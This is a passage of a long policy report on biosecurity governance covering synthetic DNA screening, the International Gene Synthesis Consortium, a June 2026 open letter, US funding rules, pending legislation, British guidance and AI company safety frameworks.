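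Screening was expensive from the start because experts had to examine the orders that software flagged. In 2009 two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed dropping expert review and having software compare orders with a preselected list of worrying sequences. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and after criticism they withdrew it within about two months. That November they joined Blue Heron Biotech, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol kept human review.

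The International Gene Synthesis Consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a separate US organisation. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies are both members, Quartz (2026) reported. In an earlier announcement, the gene synthesis consortium welcomed BGI, a large Chinese company, and the University of Edinburgh's Genome Foundry, its first academic member. Members accept the protocol as organisations, so Twist's commitment to screen its orders would remain even if its head of biosecurity left.

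### What members have to do

The original protocol had five parts: checking sequences, checking customers, keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, and complying with regulations. According to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, published at the launch, every member compares each complete sequence with the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public collection. Members also screen the protein that the DNA would produce. When the software finds a match to a pathogen or toxin, a human expert accepts the order, rejects it, or asks for further checks on the customer.

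Customers must give their institution, address and contact details, and the company compares their names with official lists. If someone wants a controlled sequence, the company verifies the customer independently and asks what the material is for. The 2017 version allows members to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories that demonstrably do legitimate research. It also requires the consortium to update its database every year.

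Members keep their screening records for eight years. The US government later recommended the same period because prosecutors have eight years to bring charges for illegally possessing biological agents. An earlier suppliers' group worked out with the FBI how companies could report suspicious orders, but Epstein and colleagues note that companies still find it difficult to report a customer to law enforcement when they need that customer's trust and hold its commercial secrets.

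The current protocol is version 3.0, from September 2024, according to Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares this protocol with an international standard and with British and American government guidance, and finds that they largely agree on how suppliers should screen customers. Under this shared approach, suppliers should verify the identity of everyone who buys synthetic DNA. When an order contains a sequence of concern (one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent), they should also confirm that the customer and the intended use are legitimate.

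Suppliers still differ in what they look for. *Screening State of Play*, which drew on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field, found that suppliers used different combinations of official guidance and control lists. Their procedures were similar, in that people reviewed flagged orders and then cleared or cancelled them. But two members could follow the procedure conscientiously and still reach different decisions about the same order.

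A company that wants to join the consortium has to pass a test showing that it can screen, but it is much less clear how a company would lose its membership. EBRC found in 2022 that the consortium did not require members to pass the test again. A supplier could therefore have screened well when it joined and neglected its software since, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) says that nobody can check whether a supplier's screening is up to date.

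In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, Mackelprang (2025) recommended requiring researchers with US federal grants to buy from suppliers whose sequence screening had passed a third-party assessment. She suggested a deadline of 1 January 2026.

### What a laboratory can know about its supplier

Protein designers who promise to buy only from suppliers that follow industry-standard screening practices rely on this system. The pledge does not name the consortium, but the consortium's protocol is one of the obvious standards to use, and membership is the easiest evidence for a laboratory to find. A laboratory could also buy from a non-member that follows an equivalent standard, though it would be sensible to ask that supplier for written confirmation.

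The laboratory then has to make sure that everyone who orders on its behalf, including the university's purchasing office and any company it hires to make proteins, uses the same suppliers. It should keep the invoices and answer the supplier's questions promptly. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, revised US guidance also recommends that customers tell the supplier when an order contains a sequence of concern and provide proof of their legitimacy with the order. A team designing antigens against a regulated virus would have to do this fairly often, while a team working on industrial enzymes might never need to.

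A laboratory that does all this has kept its promise even if its supplier screens badly. The laboratory has no practical way to find out, because the supplier can't show one customer the orders it refused from another. Outsiders can check this commitment more easily than the others, but they can hardly check the screening it relies on.

Customers can still influence suppliers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives an example in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). A German supplier adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants, which at the time came with a rule on where to buy DNA. The protein designers might hope for a similar market effect, though this one depended on government funding.

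### Why a careful supplier can lose business

Screening mostly benefits people other than the supplier. A company that refuses a dangerous order makes the public safer, but it loses the sale and still has to pay the person who reviewed it. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators might struggle to trace the material to the company that made it. A supplier can reasonably expect never to face consequences for skipping the checks, and skipping them lets it charge less than a rival that screens.

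The cost of screening becomes a bigger problem as DNA gets cheaper. When the US government consulted on its guidance, some respondents said that screening had become a larger share of the cost of an order, and many said the greatest expense was expert review of false alarms. Automation can reduce that work, but the suppliers rejected one cheap automatic system in 2009 because it missed too much.

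Comparing sequences is now the inexpensive part of screening. IFP says no supplier in 2026 can credibly call it unaffordable, because free tools exist. Checking customers takes more labour, since staff have to look up their publications, affiliations and any sanctions. In a study that IFP cites, this cost $14.04 per customer when a person did it and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so for someone who orders only once, the human check would cost 7% to 20% of the sale and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. The cost matters less for regular customers, because the supplier can spread it over many orders.

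Even a small cost is hard to justify to shareholders when it brings in no revenue. Responsible suppliers have repeatedly asked governments to hold everyone to the same rules, according to IFP.

### How many suppliers screen, and how well

The consortium's founders said in 2009 that they represented about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In 2024, *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* estimated that members monitor 80% of global DNA synthesis. Neither figure seems to come from an independent count. It would be surprising if the share had stayed the same, because the industry changed a great deal in those 15 years.

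Members make up a much smaller share of companies. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, so the consortium's 23 members in 2022 would be about one supplier in nine. This ratio doesn't estimate how many suppliers screen, because the two counts are from different years and some non-members screen too. But it shows how most DNA could come from companies that screen while most companies remain outside the consortium, and the number of companies would matter to someone looking for a careless supplier.

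Evidence of how well suppliers screen is patchy. Epstein and colleagues write that a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found pervasive voluntary compliance with US guidance. But in a 2024 demonstration described by Berman, MIT researchers showed how easily they could order gene fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. According to the IFP guide, a supplier sent a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome to the guide's writers at their shared office in 2025 without asking any questions. In either case, the recipients would have needed much more material and considerable skill to make a virus.

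Larger tests exist, but outsiders can't examine most of them. IFP cites a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though it acknowledges heated debate over the study's methods. It also refers to several unpublished studies that support the general finding. One was a collaboration with EBRC, which had announced in its *International Engagement Bootcamp* that it would test suppliers in 2024 and 2025 with support from Sentinel Bio. Some suppliers that claimed to screen did so inadequately.

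It makes sense to keep such results secret, because a detailed report could help people who intend harm. But readers then have to trust those who have seen the results, who in this case work at Sentinel Bio, which helps fund the field and supports a legal mandate. They disclose this connection, and it doesn't make them wrong, but a government considering a law should ask to see the studies.

### Where the figure of 80% comes from

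According to IFP's guide, roughly 80% of suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. This target is a proportion of companies, so it should not be confused with the consortium's share of the market. It also covers makers of benchtop synthesisers and requires companies to check both sequences and customers.

The number is based on a model that the guide's writers built in 2025 with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist. The model follows an imaginary attacker through a series of steps, each with a probability. Before he approaches any supplier, he may give up or the police may intervene. Otherwise he may find a supplier that doesn't screen, or one that screens but misses the problem. If a supplier catches him, it may report him. If he is still free and willing, he tries again.

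According to the model, screening achieves almost nothing when few suppliers do it, and raising the share from 10% to 20% hardly helps. Protection improves quickly once more than 50% or 60% of suppliers screen, and becomes meaningful at about 70% to 80%. The guide sets 80% as an ambitious goal but says it is not a special threshold.

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those recognise a dangerous one. Then 72% of all suppliers would refuse it, and an attacker who chose a supplier at random would succeed 28% of the time. If refusals had no consequences, he could keep trying until he succeeded, so screening would only delay him. If each refusal had a 50% chance of ending his efforts, through arrest or discouragement, his overall chance of success would be about 44%. If only 20% of suppliers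 screened, it would be about 90%.

So the benefit depends heavily on what happens after a supplier refuses an order. The voluntary system looks weak at that point because suppliers find it hard to report their customers. IFP describes its model and offers it on request, but its guide does not give the probabilities it used for arrest or discouragement. Without them, a reader can accept the general result but has little reason to prefer 80% to 70% or 90%.

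The model also requires that attackers cannot easily tell which suppliers screen. IFP illustrates this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison shows that uncertainty can deter people, but it doesn't match the model well, because in the model screening has almost no benefit at low coverage. A professional thief who steals many cars will probably take one with a transmitter eventually, whereas an attacker might need to succeed only once.

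For the same reason, IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen. The protein designers suggested something similar, a list of suitable suppliers that laboratories could share. Both positions make sense, because a list that shows conscientious laboratories where to buy also helps anyone who wants to avoid being checked. Laboratories could share their lists privately, but the consortium's members have a commercial reason to advertise their membership. A law covering every supplier in a country would mostly remove the conflict, because buyers there would no longer need a list.

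### The letter of June 2026

The letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* is dated 4 June 2026 but appeared late the previous evening, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another US think tank, were the main organisers. IFP published its guide the same day.

The signers ask Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and of the equipment for making them. Suppliers and manufacturers would look for sequences of concern and verify that customers were legitimate before shipping. Suppliers would also have to record orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat the initial check missed. Participants at the Seattle summit discussed this kind of logging, but the protein design pledge left it out. The signers want Congress to act in its current session. They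 suggest that states also consider rules, but only ones based on existing federal and industry guidelines, so that suppliers don't face conflicting laws.

The letter is fairly restrained about AI, describing the evidence on present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" and arguing that screening would be worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. This probably helped the organisers recruit people who disagree about much else in AI policy, such as the chief executives of AI companies and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*.

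A newsletter from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026) reported 69 signatories in the first week. The version of the letter in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) has 69 names in its main list and 58 additional names. The main list is roughly grouped, and the table follows those groups.

| Group | Names | Examples |
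|---|---|---|
| Technology | 20 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) |
| DNA synthesis and related businesses | 10 | Emily Leproust (Twist Bioscience), Jason Gammack (Ansa Biotechnologies), Kevin Flyangolts (Aclid) |
| Life sciences and biotechnology | 19 | David Baker (University of Washington), Drew Endy (Stanford University), Kevin Esvelt (MIT) |
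| Security, law and policy | 20 | Christine Wormuth (NTI), Richard Danzig (former Secretary of the Navy), Alex Tabarrok (George Mason University) |

Eight of the ten people in the second group work for companies that make DNA: four for Twist, three for Ansa and one for ATUM (formerly DNA2.0). The law they are asking for would bind their own employers. Those companies already screen, so the law would probably add little to their costs, and it would impose the same expense on rivals that don't screen. The additional names include the head of another DNA company, Ribbon Bio. Nobody from GenScript or BGI is on either list, which may only reflect the letter's focus on American law.

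The technology executives have less at stake, since the new duties would fall on DNA suppliers. Signing also doesn't commit any of the 127 people to anything in their own work. A biologist could sign and then order from a supplier that doesn't screen without contradicting the letter.

At least nine signers of the letter are also listed as signers or supporters of the 2024 pledge. Baker and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed the pledge, and Leproust, Flyangolts, James Diggans, Mark Dybul, Tom Inglesby, Claire Qureshi and Jaime Yassif supported it. Baker and Horvitz had promised to buy from suppliers that screen, and now they asked the government to make sure that all American suppliers do. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who are on neither 2024 list, were presumably more willing to sign a request to Congress than ten commitments about protein design.

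Signatures like these can still be useful. Wormuth, who heads NTI, wrote the next day that she had signed because a mandate was a practical and effective way to reduce a growing risk. Later in June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cited the open letter when it wrote to the White House science office to ask about screening. It is unclear whether the signatures changed any votes.

### Objections to a mandate

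Some people doubt that the danger justifies a law. Epstein and colleagues describe a long-standing argument that making a pathogen takes practical skill that nobody can download or buy, so cheaper DNA matters less than it seems. A recent eight-week laboratory study of 153 novices, co-funded by Sentinel Bio, gives them some support. AI models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus. However, the novices with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and models have improved since. The letter's signers are assuming that this trend will continue, which seems reasonable for a precaution that takes years to put in place.

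Suppliers would bear the cost at first, then pass some of it on to their customers. IFP cites analyses by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimated that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, or a net £150 million a year over 20 years. Most of that gain comes from avoiding pandemics, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how many attempts screening would stop. Nobody knows either number well, so the cost estimate deserves more confidence than the benefit estimate.

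Small suppliers object that a law written around the methods of large companies, which already have screening staff, could drive out newcomers. Economists call this regulatory capture. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a uniform standard would instead support innovation and make capture harder, and notes that small companies can use several free or open-source screening tools as well as commercial ones. This answers the objection well for sequence screening, but less completely for customer checks, which take most of the labour, unless the cheaper AI-assisted methods prove reliable outside a study. A shared credential, which researchers would obtain once and show to every supplier, could also help.

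Quartz reported that opponents have also raised the problem of deciding which sequences to flag. Governments have avoided this question for years. In 2010 US officials declined to supply a database of dangerous sequences beyond those they already regulated, because they had no objective way to compile one. IFP concedes that governments cannot enforce a standard that doesn't exist, but says a voluntary group of suppliers, scientists and software developers has since classified more than 1.1 million sequences for regulators to use. Someone would have to keep updating the list, and a law that fixed its contents would soon be out of date.

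Screening software will never be perfect either, as Microsoft's study of AI-altered toxins showed. IFP replies that this is a less urgent problem than suppliers who don't screen at all. In laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins altered in a similar way did not reliably keep their function. Customer checks and records also provide some protection when software misses a sequence. These points are fair for now but weaken as design tools improve.

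Foreign suppliers are the hardest problem for an American law. By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of suppliers of gene-length DNA, China 33% and the European Union 11%. Berman argues that the world is only as safe as its least regulated country, and wants a binding international agreement. IFP rejects the idea that one careless supplier undoes the others' screening, since an attacker may not know which supplier is careless. But by IFP's own count, a national law would fall far short. Even if every supplier in all three places screened, that would cover only 69% of companies, and reaching 80% would require another 11 percentage points from elsewhere.

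Berman and IFP both think large economies could extend their influence through trade and purchasing. A country could restrict imports from suppliers that don't screen, or refuse to buy from them with public money. The German supplier's decision suggests that this can work on companies that want American customers, but it would do little about those that sell mainly in their own countries.

A mandate would also need enforcement, but the letter includes no proposals for it, such as audits or penalties. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, one signer argues that a federal standard must have both, because without them it would be voluntary in practice. American experience supports this argument. After a 2024 federal framework let suppliers vouch for their own screening, tests found that some suppliers' screening was not good enough.

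## What governments do: convene, fund, set buying rules and legislate

The signers of the June 2026 letter wanted Congress to make American DNA suppliers screen their orders. Five months later the White House issued a narrower rule. By October 2027, scientists with federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, though laboratories without that money can still buy from anyone.

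Even this is more forceful than most of what the US and British governments have done about AI and biology. They have sent officials to meetings, commissioned studies and formed partnerships with AI companies. None of these steps requires protein designers or DNA suppliers to change anything.

### Meetings and evidence

The White House science office sent representatives to the Seattle summit in 2023 but took on no duties under the pledge that followed.

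The British government has also convened meetings of its own. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, lists technical talks with the European Union that covered DNA screening. It also lists a workshop that Britain co-hosted for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which was preparing a recommendation on responsible innovation in synthetic biology. Such meetings can bring national standards closer, which would help an industry that sells across borders.

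Governments also pay for evidence. The US Department of Defense requested the National Academies' 2025 study of AI in the life sciences, which considered how biological tools could add to the risk of misuse or help reduce it. More than 1,800 experts informed the work, according to the Institute for Protein Design, whose former executive director, Lynda Stuart, co-chaired it. Such a study needs people who understand protein design, but the department was taking advice partly from someone who had already helped draft the field's voluntary pledge.

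The study gave officials a careful account of what the tools could and could not do, but a single study dates quickly, and the committee's judgement about designing viruses was soon out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has chosen to report annually. Its first *Frontier Trends Report* came out in December 2025, and the government planned a second within a year of July 2026. But these reports cover the most advanced AI models, so they don't replace a regular survey of the specialised tools that protein designers build.

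### Britain's partnership with AI companies

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million from a £165 million programme, with the rest going to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

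OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in total, but little of it seems to be cash. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Credits are prepaid use of a company's own models at prices the company sets, so the commitments may cost the companies much less than £200 million.

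Two other companies are partners, but no sum is stated for either. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to" provide access to its models. Basecamp Research, a London company that builds biological AI models, will provide access to its own.

This managed access may be worth more to the lab than the credits, and it could help researchers working on a vaccine considerably.

But none of these contributions commits a company to safe conduct. A company could hand over every credit and still test its next model poorly or weaken its own safety framework. The announcement does not commit the companies to anything about how they will evaluate or release their models, and the lab's first tasks do not include checking either. The AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, received extra money in the same package (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*).

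The lab will also depend on companies that a future British law might regulate. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the prime minister on AI, Reid reports. There is nothing improper in that, and few other companies could supply comparable models. But it makes independent advice more important, and the government has yet to give details of the lab's scientific advisory committee.

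### The American buying rule

Like a charity, a government can attach conditions to the research it funds without passing a new law, but its funding reaches many more laboratories. The US government took years to use this power for DNA screening. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a web page from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, describes guidance that recommends checking the recipients of sequences of concern and recording each transfer. Companies and customers could ignore this guidance.

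In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding. From 26 April 2025, scientists funded by bodies such as the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy would probably have to check that their supplier complied, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. But they had to look for little evidence. A maker of benchtop synthesisers, for example, could post a statement on its website or send one to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Center's *Manufacturers* (2024).

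In May 2025, within weeks of that start date, President Trump ordered a revision, due in August. In July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the White House science office its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), which presented screening as a way to protect both national security and America's lead in biotechnology. The administration had not issued a new policy by the end of August.

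Meanwhile, the old framework's timetable still applied. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that a stricter stage was due on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. This is the right direction for AI-designed proteins, but it is much harder to do, and eleven days before the deadline the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

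The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grant holder, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, must approve the supplier's screening system.

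The table compares the new policy with the framework it replaced.

| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | A screening system that NIST has verified, with tests of suppliers as well |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
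| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

These changes deal with several weaknesses of the voluntary system. A laboratory cannot tell whether its supplier screens well, but NIST can test that. Suppliers find it awkward to report their own customers, and the new policy no longer relies on them for all of the reporting. The protein design pledge was unclear about benchtop synthesisers, but federally funded buyers now have a clear rule about them.

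The penalties are also far harsher than anything in a pledge. A violator can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its law against defrauding public programmes. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against her whole institution, which gives a university a strong reason to monitor what all its laboratories order.

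More than half of the pledge's signatories work in the United States, and many of the academics among them probably have federal grants. For these academics, the promise to buy from suppliers that screen is about to become mostly a condition of employment. The promise will still add something for privately funded work and for signatories in other countries. The policy does not cover the pledge's other subjects, such as testing software before release.

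### Limits of a rule about grants

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The White House says officials should implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI finds no mechanism for doing this. A supplier that serves both covered and private customers may decide it is simpler to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

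Several biosecurity specialists gave the policy qualified approval. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he found some of its key terms vague and expected it to create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it applies only in the United States and only to newly sold synthesisers. The government encourages manufacturers to take back older machines but does not require it. Gronvall also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, since screening is only one of many measures.

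Funding is perhaps the most immediate worry. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the screening systems and look for their weaknesses within the 340 days over which the policy takes effect. Endy doubted whether the funding would arrive in time, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding." NIST does have a head start, because the programme described on its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* page was already running before November. But if the agency falls behind, certification could still depend on much the same company statements as before.

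A future president could also rewrite the policy, which calls for a review at least every four years.

The US government used the same kind of leverage on research in July 2026, when it banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful, with serious consequences for society. The penalties closely resemble those for DNA purchases, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Institutions that take federal money must assess all their life sciences research for such risks and monitor some research that the government does not fund. Funding conditions can therefore apply to research outside the grant, but only at institutions that want federal money.

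### The bills in Congress

A law could bind suppliers directly, whoever their customers are. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026 with the backing of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

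Under its other provisions, NIST would run a "sandbox" where people could test biosecurity tools and officials could try more flexible rules. The government would also have to review which federal bodies oversee biosecurity, plan how to fill the gaps between them, and begin carrying out that plan within existing law. In the long run, the review and plan might matter as much as the screening duty, because different agencies can be responsible for a design tool, the DNA it leads to and the laboratory that uses both.

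In October, Raj Panjabi, a former White House official, wrote that the bill had not moved since January. By 12 November, neither it nor a House bill, H.R. 10197, had passed, and NTI was urging sponsors to combine the two. NTI wants a single law covering every provider, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, with binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. Under that law, NIST would test screening systems against AI-designed sequences as well as familiar ones.

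NTI aims for enactment early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The signers of the June letter had asked for action in the current session, so NTI is in effect conceding that this is unlikely.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes an unusual combination of support for the proposal from both parties and from the industry it would regulate. That support does not guarantee a bill time on the Senate floor, and Hopkins also lists obstacles including congressional gridlock, limits on the reach of American law, and the risk of regulatory capture.

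Hopkins thinks American requirements could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. The new buying rule already creates some of that pressure, since a supplier in Germany or Singapore will need certification to sell to a federally funded laboratory. The rule may therefore reach further than an ordinary domestic law. But a foreign supplier with few such customers can ignore it, as can an American supplier that sells only to private buyers.

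### British guidance and a possible law

Britain has screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA, but no legal duty to follow it. In the year to July 2026, the government surveyed people in the field on how widely they had adopted the guidance. The July progress report doesn't include the results, though the government said it would use them to update its approach. The government planned to decide within another year whether the guidance should become law.

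The same report contains a less noticed plan that could eventually matter more to protein designers. Ministers intended to look at options for legislation that would "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities." A British law on those terms might cover design software, whereas the American bills concentrate on making DNA. The plan is at a very early stage, however, and the government promised to legislate only as soon as parliamentary time allowed.

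Keir Starmer's government, which published the report, has since left office. The October announcement of the AI Biosecurity Lab does not mention either plan.

### An appeal to everybody

Much of the advice governments receive is too general to act on. In 2025 the AIxBio Global Forum, NTI's group of AI and biology specialists, produced the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. The signatories warn that AI could help malicious people make known biological agents and could make it possible to design worse ones. They think a sophisticated attacker might be able to design worse agents within a few years if safeguards do not improve, though they call the timing uncertain.

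The page lists 43 names, including George Church of Harvard, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Others are at institutions in China, India, Nigeria and Singapore. Sarah Carter, Andrew Hebbeler and Claire Qureshi, three of the protein design pledge's ten drafters, also signed. So did Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, though nobody from Anthropic is on either of that pledge's lists.

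The signatories ask governments, industry, universities, charities and civil society to work together on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches." They don't specify whether governments should fund laboratories, regulate DNA suppliers or wait. The statement sets no deadline, assigns no specific tasks, binds no government or company, and contains no commitments for the signatories themselves. Its value is as evidence that people from several countries and professions see the same danger, even though some of them disagree about policy.

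### Panjabi's triggers

Raj Panjabi used to be the White House's senior biosecurity official and is on the protein design pledge's list of supporters. In October 2026 he argued that governments should agree in advance which events will make them act and what action they will take.

In his example, from 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to tell President Biden at once. Panjabi said no, because his team had already chosen sustained transmission between people as the signal that would justify an alarm. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that the agreed trigger protected officials from both overreacting and missing a real emergency.

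He proposes three triggers for AI, each paired with a response. The first is evidence that someone without advanced biological training used AI to overcome laboratory problems that once needed an expert's judgement. The response would be independent testing of AI models before release. The second is an AI-generated sequence of concern appearing in an order to a DNA supplier or in an automated laboratory. The response would be tools for marking and tracing designs. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The response would be wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

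Neither the protein designers nor the people who test their tools have agreed on a threshold for action, and biological design badly needs one. The voluntary accord between AI companies and the White House that Panjabi discusses also leaves the companies largely free to decide when a risk has become serious.

The triggers, though, match their actions less well than in the Cambodian case. Governments would have to introduce independent tests before anyone could detect the first event, and tracing tools before anyone could detect the second. Wider screening is more clearly a response, but it is slow. The new American policy arrived 15 months late and will take most of a year to come fully into force.

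The wording is also vague enough that one official could reasonably say the mixed results of the laboratory study with 153 novices met Panjabi's first trigger, while another could say they fell far short. Transmission of a virus between people is hard to measure too, but specialists had decades of practice at it before 2023.

### The case against moving early

Some people who take the risk seriously still worry about regulating too soon. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, warns that overreaching rules could slow American biomedical and AI research and that weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse. It considers both outcomes threats to national security.

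In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (2024), Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, doubted that anyone could yet write sensible regulation for biological tools, because neither the risks nor the possible remedies were well enough understood. They also did not consider testing the tools a practical way to measure risk at that stage. A law based on such limited understanding would probably catch many harmless models and heavily burden small academic groups that have nobody to handle the paperwork. Some of these groups might stop publishing their software.

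That objection is much stronger against rules on software than against rules on DNA. A scientist who has to buy DNA from a certified supplier may pay slightly more and wait longer for some orders, but she can still publish her model, including its weights. Requiring a licence to release a model would directly restrict openness, which the protein designers treat as their starting point.

Two American cases suggest that even a well-aimed rule can be hard to follow if it is poorly timed. DNA companies approached the October 2026 deadline without the guidance they needed. The gain-of-function policy gave agencies up to 120 days to explain how they would apply it, while lawyers were telling universities to start preparing at once. In both cases the duty came before the instructions, a problem governments can avoid while keeping the rule.

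Waiting also has risks, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. In the meantime, Smith and colleagues wanted the British government to review the risks regularly, using scientific literature and expert advice, and to fund research into safeguards that could be built into the tools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience later did much of this reviewing when it worked with RAND Europe on the Global Risk Index.

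### The request no government seems to have made

Smith and colleagues also proposed that the government write guidelines on responsible development and ask the makers of biological tools to accept them voluntarily, while officials look into other ways to encourage compliance. Such a promise would fall between a scientists' pledge and a law. Signatories would make it to a government, which could ask them a year later what they had done.

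No government appears to have asked developers of biological design tools, as a group, for voluntary safety pledges. Britain's July 2026 report describes guidance for organisations that hold genomic data, a survey on DNA screening and possible legislation on AI-enabled biology, but no guidelines for tool developers or commitments from them. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from large AI companies, some of which also build biological tools, but it did not seek them from the university laboratories and small firms that produce much of the protein design software.

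Convening the makers of biological tools is harder than inviting seven companies to a meeting, because there are many of them, scattered across dozens of countries. A list of the few dozen most capable tools would make the task manageable, and RAND's index could serve as a first version.

Some developers would have been easy to approach, since the British signatories of the protein design pledge have already agreed to follow their government's commitments on responsible AI. If ministers decide to legislate on biological tools, they will do so without first trying the easier step of asking developers, which might have produced information about their testing.

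## Company safety frameworks compared with the pledges

No government seems to have asked protein designers as a group for safety promises, but in May 2024 the British and South Korean governments got the largest AI companies to agree to publish safety frameworks. These set out which model abilities would lead a company to add protections. A framework is longer and more specific than the protein design pledge, and it binds a whole organisation. But that organisation also writes the promise, decides when it applies and can change it.

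### How a framework works

The central idea of company safety frameworks is a promise to introduce stricter safeguards if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping people create biological weapons. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment.

A company first works out how AI could contribute to a disaster and what capabilities a model would need to do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets its thresholds where it thinks such harm becomes meaningfully more likely.

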